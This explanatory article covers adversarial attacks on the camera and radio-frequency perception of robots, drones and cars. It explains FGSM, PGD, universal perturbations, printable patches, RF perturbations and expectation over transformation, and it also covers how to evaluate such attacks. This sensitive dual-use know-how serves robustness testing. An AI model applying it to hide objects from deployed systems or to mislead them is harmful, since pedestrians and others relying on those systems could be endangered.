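# Adversarial Attacks on Camera and Radio-Frequency Perception in Embodied AI

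## How robots use cameras and radio, and what an adversarial example is

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world, such as a delivery robot, a drone or a self-driving car. Most recognise their surroundings with neural networks that process camera images, and many add radar or other radio receivers. An adversarial attack on perception deliberately changes one of these signals so that the network's output is wrong. The change may be a few altered pixels, a printed sticker beside the road, or a weak radio waveform that an attacker transmits on top of a legitimate one. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the changed input an adversarial example.

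Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them back to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported them for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and image they tested, they could construct a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. Work on radio classifiers followed about five years later.

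### From image to movement

The camera on a delivery robot approaching a crossing produces many frames a second. Each pixel of a frame is three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a modest 640-by-480 frame holds 921,600 numbers. A neural network called an object detector turns each frame into a list of boxes, each with a label (pedestrian, car, bicycle) and a confidence score, and the software drops the boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker then matches boxes across frames, so that a pedestrian who appears in successive frames becomes a single track with a position and a speed. The planner predicts where each track will go over the next few seconds and picks a path, which a controller converts into wheel commands.

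A detector's errors pass through a tracker before they affect the robot's movement. Trackers normally keep following an object through a few missed detections, so missing a pedestrian for one frame may make no difference. But because trackers carry information from one frame to the next, they can also prolong an error. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes an attack called Tracker Hijacking that perturbs only a few frames and leaves the tracker wrong for much longer.

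Some newer agents use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements, without a separate list of bounding boxes for an engineer to inspect. Many recent systems also build on a shared image encoder such as CLIP, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers that other networks use. Li and colleagues point out that a weakness in such an encoder passes to every system built on it.

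### Radio signals that devices send, and radio signals that objects reflect

RF recognition means using a learned model to classify radio-frequency signals, and the term covers two tasks. In the first, the model classifies a signal that a device has transmitted. A drone is often the device that someone else's equipment is trying to recognise this way. In the second, a system sends out a radio wave, or uses one that is already present, and infers what reflected it. A car does this with its own radar.

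A model that analyzes transmitted signals may have to identify the modulation, the scheme by which the transmitter encodes bits onto a radio wave, or the individual device that sent the signal. An eavesdropper who knows nothing else about a signal needs to know its modulation before trying to extract the message. Individual devices can be identified because manufacturing leaves small imperfections in filters, oscillators and clocks, so no two transmitters are quite alike. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) lists the resulting quirks, such as a slight offset in frequency, that together make up an RF fingerprint. The advantage, according to *From Identification to Discovery* (2026), is that a receiver can identify a device without decoding the identifier in the packet header.

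The third label such models produce is the presence of a drone, which they detect from the radio link between the drone and its controller. *A Multiclass Acoustic Dataset and Interactive Tool for Analyzing Drone Signatures* (2025) reports published accuracies of up to 100% for detecting a drone and over 94% for identifying its type on DroneRF, a public set of curated recordings. This kind of detector cannot detect a drone that flies a stored route with its radio off.

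The raw data in all these cases is a stream of I/Q samples. For each sample, the receiver compares the incoming wave with a steady reference wave and records two numbers, the part in step with the reference (in-phase, or I) and the part a quarter of a cycle out of step (quadrature, or Q). When the pair is plotted as a point on a plane, its distance from the origin is the signal's amplitude and its angle is the phase. For example, the pair (0.6, 0.8) represents an amplitude of 1 and a phase of about 53 degrees. Many modulation schemes are rules for moving that point around. Some networks take the pairs directly as input. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) attacks one such network, which takes 128 I values and 128 Q values and picks one of 11 modulation types.

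Other systems first convert the samples into a spectrogram, an image of the signal's energy with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A drone's control link typically hops between narrow frequency bands, so it appears on a spectrogram as scattered short bars. The spectrogram then usually goes to a network designed for image detection, as *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025) describes. The mathematics of image attacks applies almost unchanged, except that an attacker transmitting over the air cannot change pixels individually, because any waveform alters many of them at once.

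Sensing by reflection uses a radio wave whose shape the system already knows. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang et al., 2025) divides the process into four stages: collecting the signal, cleaning it, extracting features such as delay and frequency shift, and making a prediction with a learned model. The radar most used in sensing research today transmits chirps, which are tones whose frequency rises at a steady rate S. An echo from an object at distance d returns after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the frequency of the outgoing tone has risen by 2dS/c. Mixing the outgoing tone with the echo produces a tone at this difference frequency, which is proportional to the distance. The change in the echo's phase from one chirp to the next gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar, and the phase differences between several receiving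 antennas give its direction.

The radar software gathers these measurements into a point cloud, a set of points in space that each mark a reflection. Neural networks then find cars and people in the cloud. Ordinary Wi-Fi can also sense people, without a dedicated radar. A moving body disturbs the signal between two Wi-Fi devices, and models trained on these disturbances recognise gestures and activities or locate a person indoors.

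### The formal definition

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, θ, to make a loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output for input x departs from the right label y. An attacker leaves θ alone and works on the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

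$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. If the model gets x right and x + δ wrong, then x + δ is an adversarial example. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer maximises the probability of that answer instead, which makes the attack a targeted one.

The set S limits how the attacker may change the input. For images, S usually allows each pixel value to change by at most a small amount ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference, so the correct label stays the same. Without a limit like this, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a pedestrian with one of an empty road, and the model would be right to report an empty road.

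Radio needs a different limit because nobody looks at the waveform, and the natural quantity to limit is power. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) also replaces human perception with the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that a receiver gets wrong. A transmitter gains little by hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper if the intended receiver can no longer decode the message.

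Sadeghi and Larsson instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Published papers therefore report either the error rate at a fixed perturbation limit or the perturbation size needed to cause an error, and the two are not directly comparable.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A simple example shows why limiting the change to each input can offer so little protection. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "pedestrian". The attacker may change each input by up to 0.01. If they lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative weight by that amount, each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, for a total of 1.0. A score of 0.6 becomes −0.4, so the model no longer detects the pedestrian.

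If the changes stay the same size but have random signs, most of them cancel. Their sum is typically about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of the designed shift, so the score ends up near 0.59 or 0.61.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) make this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, an average weight size m and a limit ε on the change to each input, a designed perturbation can shift the score by ε × m × n, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs. When the weights are equal in size, the shift from random changes grows only with √n, so the designed perturbation shifts the score √n times as far. For the 640-by-480 camera frame, that factor would be 960. For a radio classifier with 256 inputs it would be 16, so random noise would need 256 times the power, about 24 decibels more, to shift the score as far.

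Robustness to random noise is therefore poor evidence that a network can withstand adversarial perturbations. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) describes frequency-domain methods such as spectrogram networks as generally robust against noise and interference, which is a different property from adversarial robustness. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images, and a network trained on randomly perturbed images still misclassified 86.2%.

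### Finding the perturbation: FGSM and PGD

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but an attacker can treat it as one in the neighbourhood of a given input. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

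$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM takes little compute because it needs only one gradient. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store, changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, where ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is visible, but people still read the digits correctly.

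Later work has weakened the linear account as an explanation of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The calculation with 10,000 inputs is exact for a weighted sum but only a rough guide for deeper networks. If the gradient changes as the input is perturbed, an attacker also has good reason to recompute it.

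Projected gradient descent (PGD) does exactly that. It takes several smaller steps of size α and, after each one, brings the result back inside the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps, and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed point. Under the per-pixel limit, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value.

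Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points within the limit for each of several small benchmark images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjecture, without proof, that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they accept that isolated inputs with a far higher loss could exist. A successful PGD attack therefore shows that a model is vulnerable at that limit, but a failed attack is only a reason to think it may not be.

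### One perturbation for many inputs

FGSM and PGD in this form need the exact input. That is awkward against a moving robot, because the attacker does not know what the next frame will contain. A universal perturbation avoids the problem. In the notation above, the attacker looks for a single δ that raises the average loss over a whole collection of inputs:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\big]$$

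*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) shows that PGD can find universal perturbations if it uses the average loss over a batch of inputs instead of the loss on a single input.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had earlier found such perturbations with a different method. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time, adds the smallest extra change that pushes each one over the classifier's boundary, and trims the total back to a set limit. They computed perturbations from 10,000 images, with a limit of 10 on a scale where a typical image's largest value is about 250. On 50,000 new images, these changed 77.8% to 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks the team attacked. These figures include changed labels on images the network had already misclassified, so they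 are not quite error rates. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet.

A universal perturbation still alters every pixel. *DPatch* (2018) raises the practical objection that this is hardly feasible against a web camera or an autonomous vehicle. A patch solves it by giving up on subtlety. The attacker confines the change to one region and lets the pixels inside that region take any value, so the limit in S becomes a limit on area. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, train the patch p by solving

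$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

where A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and ŷ is the class the attacker wants. Averaging over images, places and transformations is what frees the patch from any particular scene. In their demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After they put the printed sticker on the table, the label was "toaster", with 99% confidence.

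A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was much less effective than the patch at fooling the classifier. Brown and colleagues believe that a classifier trained to give one label per image learns to pick the most salient object, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. *DPatch* applies the same reasoning to object detectors, which output the boxes that a robot's tracker depends on.

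### Perturbation, jamming and spoofing

Radio engineers used the terms jamming and spoofing long before anyone attacked a neural network. Jamming means transmitting enough power to drown out the legitimate signal. Spoofing means forging a signal so that the receiver detects something that is not there, such as a car on a radar. Han and colleagues treat both as separate from adversarial perturbation, and Li and colleagues likewise classify them as "sensor attacks".

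One way to distinguish jamming, spoofing and adversarial perturbations is to ask whether each would defeat a perfect recogniser. Jamming would, because the information no longer reaches the recogniser. Spoofing would too, because the forged signal has the features of a genuine one. In *Replicating the Signature* (2026), for example, the attacker records a target device, estimates its hardware imperfections and reproduces them to impersonate it. (Simply replaying a recording works less well, because the replaying device adds imperfections of its own.) An adversarial perturbation would not defeat a perfect recogniser, because the legitimate signal is still present and legible, and the fault lies in the model.

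An adversarial perturbation becomes harder to distinguish from jamming as its power grows, because any waveform jams the signal if it is strong enough. Careful radio experiments therefore include a control with random noise of the same power, to check whether jamming alone explains a drop in accuracy. Sadeghi and Larsson did this with a universal perturbation at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 decibels, meaning that the perturbation had a tenth of the signal's power. The perturbation cut the classifier's accuracy by half, while Gaussian noise of equal power reduced it far less.

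### What the attacker knows, and where the attack carries over

Every formula so far contains θ, the parameters of the model under attack, called the victim model. An attacker who has these parameters, the architecture, and the training data has white-box access. The main reason to test with white-box access, given by NIST, is to measure a system against the worst case. With grey-box access, the attacker knows only some of this information, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe outputs.

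Papers define "black-box" differently. Flowers and colleagues use it for an attack in which the attacker has the full training dataset but not the network, which is closer to grey-box by NIST's definitions.

An attacker without θ commonly computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they trained or downloaded, and hopes that it also works on the victim. An attack transfers when it was made for one setting and still works in another, and transfer to another model is the best-known kind. It happens often, and Szegedy and colleagues observed it in 2013 even between networks trained on separate data. One explanation is that networks trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Transfer to the physical world means that a perturbation computed in software still works after printing and photographing or, for radio, after transmission and reception. Kim and colleagues (2020)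 found in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* that over-the-air attacks fail if their design ignores how the radio channel changes the waveform. Transfer to another sensor means that a change aimed at the camera also misleads the radar, or the combined estimate that an agent forms from both. Transfer to another task means that a perturbation computed against an image encoder, for example, also disrupts a detector or a robot's movements.

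Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, and attacks that need two at once tend to work less well. Brown and colleagues' patch worked in software against a network they had not used to train it. When they printed a patch and showed it to a third-party image-recognition app, it worked only if it filled a significant part of the picture. They suggest this may be because they had not adjusted the patch for printing.

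## Specifying the attacker, the perturbation limit and the measure of success

Before printing a patch like Brown and colleagues', a tester has to decide who would plausibly place it, what that person knows about the model, how large the patch may be and what counts as success. These choices can decide the result. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues made patches that defeated three object detectors almost completely in software. In the field, the same kind of patch stopped working once the camera was more than about 100 feet away.

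### Who the attacker is

An attacker who alters the scene puts up a sticker, paints a surface or leaves an object where the agent will pass. They need access to the place but not to the agent. They cannot control the camera's distance and angle or the lighting, and passers-by may notice their work.

A third party with a transmitter needs no physical access to the target, but cannot control the delay and phase with which their waveform reaches the receiver. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attacker, who disrupts a base station's learned models without coordinating with the base station or its client.

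The attacker can also be the owner of the device being recognised. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) considers a drone operator who hides their own drone from a detector. An owner can add the perturbation to the signal before transmission, which keeps the two aligned. But the owner's own receiver must still be able to decode the message, a condition that *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019) includes in its definition of the attack. In simulations by Flowers and colleagues, a transmitter using BPSK, a modulation that carries one bit per symbol, needed about 2 decibels more power (1.6 times as much) to keep its bit error rate unchanged while adding a perturbation 8 decibels weaker than the signal.

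A helper can also transmit the perturbation from a separate device, which Flowers and colleagues call "cover". One well-powered unit could then hide several small ones, but it cannot rely on being synchronised with them. It also has little time to compute, because at a typical radio rate of around 10 million samples a second, a 128-sample input lasts about 13 microseconds. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls a fresh perturbation for every input impractical at such rates and uses universal perturbations instead.

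Many software tests assume none of these attackers and add the perturbation directly to the model's input, which Flowers and colleagues call "direct access". This is useful for finding the worst case, but a real attacker would first have to break into the receiver or the computer behind the camera. Zhang and colleagues excluded such attackers from their scenario because someone already inside the network could launch more destructive attacks.

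The attacker's goal also matters. A delivery robot can resist attacks that make it miss a pedestrian but fail against attacks that make it stop for an obstacle that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide objects, so their conclusions do not cover attacks that create false ones.

### What the attacker knows and can ask

Zhang and colleagues studied the range between white-box and black-box access. They trained a small classifier to 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, then attacked it with FGSM, giving the attacker five levels of knowledge.

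| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, architecture and training data | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Even the attacker with none of these did most of the damage. However, this attacker still knew the task and trained a surrogate on very similar pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the uniformity of CIFAR-10 may explain the strong result. When they blurred the surrogate's training images to imitate a different sensor, the victim's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. They warn that the numbers will vary from case to case. The experiment tests transfer to another model and lets the attacker change every pixel digitally, so it does not show how well a printed patch would work without knowledge of the victim.

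The NIST taxonomy of attacks, co-written by Vassilev, lists the ability to query the system as one of an attacker's capabilities, separate from what the attacker knows. Flowers and colleagues describe an attacker who gets a limited number of answers from an online interface or by watching how a radio responds. Someone who holds up one patch after another and watches whether a robot stops is also querying it. The specification should state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they see labels, confidence scores or only the robot's behaviour.

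The specification should also name the kind of transfer the attack depends on. The survey *Beyond Boundaries* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes transfer to other inputs, datasets, models, tasks, types of data and hardware. It has no separate category for transfer from software to a printed patch, so anyone testing embodied agents has to state that kind explicitly.

### Perturbation limits in comparable terms

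A common limit for camera images is 8/255 per pixel. Each colour value in an ordinary image file is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

Patches have a limit on area instead. A 64-by-64-pixel patch covers 1.3% of a 640-by-480 frame. Changing the values in that patch by a root-mean-square average of 100 steps takes the same total energy as changing every value in the frame by about 12 steps. A patch can therefore use about as much energy as a faint perturbation of the whole frame, concentrated in one place. At twice the distance, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels, so a tester should report the printed size and the viewing distances too.

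Radio tests compare the power of the signal, P_s, with the power of the perturbation, P_p:

$$\text{signal-to-perturbation ratio (dB)} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_s}{P_p}$$

Sadeghi and Larsson used a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 decibels, which means the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation's amplitude is 1/√10 of the signal's, or about a third. At 20 decibels, the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power and a tenth of its amplitude.

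The same formula applies to images. If the values in an image have a root-mean-square size of 128, changing each by 8 steps produces a perturbation with a sixteenth of the image's amplitude, which puts the image about 24 decibels above the perturbation. A radio perturbation with a ratio of 10 decibels is about 25 times as powerful relative to its signal.

Flowers and colleagues made a similar conversion in the other direction. Their signals have an energy of 1 per symbol, spread over eight samples. FGSM changes I and Q by ε in every sample, so the perturbation has an energy of 2 × 8 × ε² per symbol. For a ratio of 10 decibels, this energy must be 0.1, so ε is 0.079, about eleven times the 0.007 that changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. They caution against comparing the two values directly, because the tasks differ and the image had almost 200,000 input values, compared with 256 for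 the radio classifier.

A ratio also needs a stated measurement point, because its value at the transmitter may differ greatly from its value at the victim's receiver. An attacker with a directional antenna can deliver more of the perturbation to the victim than to anyone else. The definition of the limit matters too, because a cap on amplitude does not fix the perturbation's power. Liu and colleagues cap the largest element of the perturbation relative to the signal's average amplitude, and the same 50% cap gave perturbations with 12% of the signal's power against one system and 52% against another.

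A perturbation can stay within a power limit and still be noticed. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* noted in 2019 that the literature had no definition of an imperceptible radio perturbation, and proposed defining it as any distortion that the receiver can filter out.

Testing several limits is useful because a stronger perturbation is not always more effective. Flowers and colleagues examined one signal that used QAM16, a modulation with 16 possible symbols. At the highest perturbation power, the classifier misidentified it as the closely related QAM64, but only by a narrow margin.

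### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' white-box test, the classifier got 92% of the attacked images wrong, but it had already got 27% of the clean ones wrong. If no image went from wrong to right, the attack changed 65 of every 73 correct answers to wrong ones, a success rate of 89%. The gap between the error rate under attack and the success rate is larger for weaker models. If a model's accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, its error rate under attack is 60%, but the success rate, on the same assumption, is only 20%. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the label the attacker wanted.

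Object detectors need other measures because they can also draw a box in the wrong place or report an object that is not there. Testers usually divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover, and often count a result of 0.5 or more as a match. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and 1 is a perfect score.

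Average precision summarizes performance across all detection thresholds, but a deployed robot uses only one. The missed-detection rate is the share of real objects or signals that the system fails to report at that threshold. A tester should give the false-alarm rate alongside it, since a detector that reports objects everywhere misses very little. Both rates should also be measured without the attack as a baseline.

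A detector can score poorly and still detect the object. In one of Zhang and colleagues' field images, a detector reported a patched Jeep as two objects. That counts as an error in average precision, but a vehicle that only had to avoid the Jeep might still have done so. Task failure measures the consequence directly, as the share of runs in which the agent does the wrong thing, such as entering a crossing while someone is on it. It takes more work to measure because each run gives only one result.

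### The random-noise control

Every test of a perturbation needs the control that Sadeghi and Larsson used, Gaussian noise of equal power, with both powers measured at the same point. Flowers and colleagues found that an FGSM perturbation pushed a modulation classifier below the accuracy of random guessing at a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 decibels. Gaussian noise needed 8 decibels more power to do the same, which is a ratio of about 2 decibels. Without this control, a researcher testing only at 2 decibels would have credited the perturbation's design with a failure that plain noise also causes.

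Random noise alone may also produce part of an attack's effect. In one of Liu and colleagues' systems, random noise under the same perturbation limit caused about half the loss of signal quality that their attack caused. Gazit and colleagues found that noise at 10 decibels had almost no effect on their detectors in software. Over the air, they compared the attack only with recordings made without it, so their evidence that the effect there was not simple interference comes from the software test.

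The control for an adversarial object in the scene is a similar object without the optimised design or placement. Zhang and colleagues tested corner reflectors, metal shapes that appear as bright spots in radar images, by adding simulated reflections to pictures of military vehicles. Reflectors at the centre of the vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision, the average over all classes, from 57% to 32%. With reflectors in random places it stayed at 57%, so the placement clearly mattered. In their field test of the patches, they used an unpatched Jeep for comparison, so they could not separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the vehicle. A plain poster of the same size would have helped to do so.

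A tester may also want to know whether an attacker would use an optimised perturbation at all. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to disguise a recorded voice from a speaker-identification model that was right 82% of the time. An adversarial perturbation reduced this to 70%, adding static to 56%, and lowering the sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the adversarial method, which was designed for speech-to-text models, and the static was not matched to it in size. But it shows that a crude method can reduce accuracy more than a sophisticated attack designed for a different kind of model.

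### How many trials

Suppose a robot stops correctly in all 100 trials of an attack. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 100 trials raises the bound to about 4.7%.

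The bound applies only to the attack and conditions tested. A different patch, a wet road or an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the robot's defences) needs its own trials.

Repeated measurements may not be independent. Liu and colleagues collected 8,000 measurements for each method at each client position, but these came from five ten-second rounds, and measurements within a round share the same surroundings and equipment. The number of independent trials to use in a bound may therefore be closer to five than to 8,000.

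Zhang and colleagues also explicitly assume that errors are uncorrelated between frames. They calculate that even if a patch fooled a detector in 99% of frames, video at 30 frames a second would still contain a correct detection every 3.3 seconds on average, enough for a good algorithm to track the vehicle. But a patch that works from one angle will probably still work in the next frame, when the angle has barely changed. A 99% success rate could therefore mean one second of correct detections followed by 99 seconds of none, which would make the vehicle much harder to track.

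### What changed between software and the field

Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial patches under assumptions that favoured the attacker. In their scenario, one side searches aerial imagery for a valuable vehicle that the other side wants to hide. They trained three detectors on different sets of overhead images, gave the attacker complete knowledge of each, and optimised the patches to be printable and robust to changes of scale. Pasting the patches digitally into the detectors' own training images reduced detection to nearly zero.

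They then filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet as it drove around a remote property, with patches on the vehicle and on the ground along its route. The patches disrupted the detectors at low altitude. Above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly and the effect disappeared.

The comparison combines transfer to the physical world with transfer to unfamiliar scenery. The detectors had no "Jeep" class, two of them were not designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The comparison is still informative because the detectors located the unpatched Jeep in most frames. The dependence on altitude is the clearest evidence that image resolution was the main obstacle.

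Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. They estimate that, at realistic surveillance distances, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. This conclusion does not apply to delivery robots or cars, which have to recognise many objects within 30 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about two seconds.

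Zhang and colleagues cited a newer attack on speaker recognition that needed only queries and reached 70% to 100% success over the air, but such tests typically placed the loudspeaker and microphone side by side in a quiet room. Later radio experiments have also used short distances. Liu and colleagues transmitted their perturbations across a 10-by-7-metre laboratory, and Gazit and colleagues tested drones in an office, 3 to 7 metres from the receiving antenna.

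## Camera attacks that survive printing, lighting and movement

To mislead a robot, a perturbation computed on an image file must be printed and then captured by the robot's camera. Both steps alter the pattern, so perturbations that work in software often fail in the physical world.

### What printing and distance do to a perturbation

Printers cannot produce every colour a file can hold, and they reproduce the rest inexactly. Sun, shade and streetlights rescale every colour the camera records. A moving or badly focused camera blurs the picture, and compression then discards some fine detail.

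Distance does the most harm to fine patterns. Suppose an attacker changes a sign in a checkerboard pattern, raising alternate pixel values by 8 and lowering the rest by 8. From twice as far away, each camera pixel covers a two-by-two block, and the changes cancel exactly. If the attacker had raised the whole block by 8, the camera would still have captured the full change. Computing an attack on the digital file alone does not favour blocks over checkerboards.

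Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, were the first to measure how often adversarial images stop working once they are printed and photographed. They computed perturbations against the image classifier Inception v3, printed the images, photographed the prints with a phone held roughly straight on, and ran the cropped photographs through the same classifier. Their measure, the destruction rate, is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier gets right after printing and photographing.

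With each pixel changed by at most 16 steps out of 255, FGSM lost 12.5% of its successes when the pictures were photographed. An iterative attack that pushes each picture towards the class the network considers least likely lost 72.2%. On the digital images, the iterative attack had cut accuracy to 1% and FGSM to 36%. On the photographs, accuracy was 60% under the iterative attack and still 36% under FGSM. Accuracy on photographs of unaltered pictures was between 71% and 80%, so the iterative attack had little effect left. Kurakin and colleagues explain that iterative methods rely on subtler changes, which depend on exact pixel values.

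Keeping only pictures on which the iterative attack had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence in software did not help either, as the destruction rate rose to 87.5%. In separate tests with simulated changes, brightness and contrast adjustments undid fewer than 20% of the successes for every attack, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those from iterative attacks.

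*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a worse result for simple attacks, using six printed pictures and limits of 2 to 16 steps. Ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations did not survive printing, and the classifier labelled the photographs correctly. The paper's own method computes the loss from the model's predictions on real photographs, then passes the gradient back to the file as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. This cut accuracy on the photographs to zero in many cases. The same perturbations did poorly in software, so screening them there first would have discarded the ones that worked on paper. Six pictures are too few to settle how often printing alone defeats a simple attack, and the answer probably depends on the printer.

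### The doubt about moving cameras

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat sheets from a fairly constant position, whereas a road sign grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame as a car approaches. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this movement would defeat the attacks. They perturbed photographs of stop signs by up to 51 steps, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres away.

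Lu and colleagues found that at half a metre, the object detector YOLO detected 65% of unaltered signs and 29% of those altered with an iterative attack. At a metre and a half, it detected 28% and 27% respectively. They then drove towards printed signs fixed over a real one, and the detector misread an altered sign in only two frames, as a sports ball. They concluded that a car could recognise the sign by majority vote over successive frames.

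However, the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs at the longer distance, so the attack had few detections left to suppress there. The team's attack on a traffic-sign classifier grew stronger with distance. Its coarser FGSM patterns reduced recognition to 70% of the normal level at half a metre and to 23% at a metre and a half. Distance therefore weakens a perturbation only when the perturbation's scale does not suit that distance, and the team had computed every perturbation for a single view. They ended by asking whether anyone could construct an example that worked in most viewing conditions.

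### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how to do it. Their work first appeared in the same month, and their method, expectation over transformation, has become the standard remedy. The attacker decides in advance how the camera might see the object and optimises the average result over all those views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \varepsilon$$

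Here x is the original picture or surface texture, x′ is the altered one, and ŷ is the class the attacker wants. Each t is one simulated way of printing, placing, lighting and photographing the object, T is the range of such ways, and d measures how different two pictures look. The limit ε therefore applies to what the camera sees, averaged over views. The computation repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of random views from T, each with its own distance, angle, lighting, colour error and camera noise.
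2. Apply each view to the current pattern and run the model on the resulting pictures.
3. Average the loss over the batch and compute its gradient with respect to the pattern, which means differentiating through the simulated view as well as the network.
4. Change the pattern slightly in the direction that helps, bring its colours back into the valid range, and draw new views.

Averaging gradients over many views removes the parts of a pattern that work only from some of them. If raising a colour helps the attack up close but hurts it at a distance, the two gradients largely cancel and the colour barely changes. Athalye and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that universal perturbations, which are averaged over scenes instead of views, do not necessarily keep working when the view changes. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch over both scenes and views.

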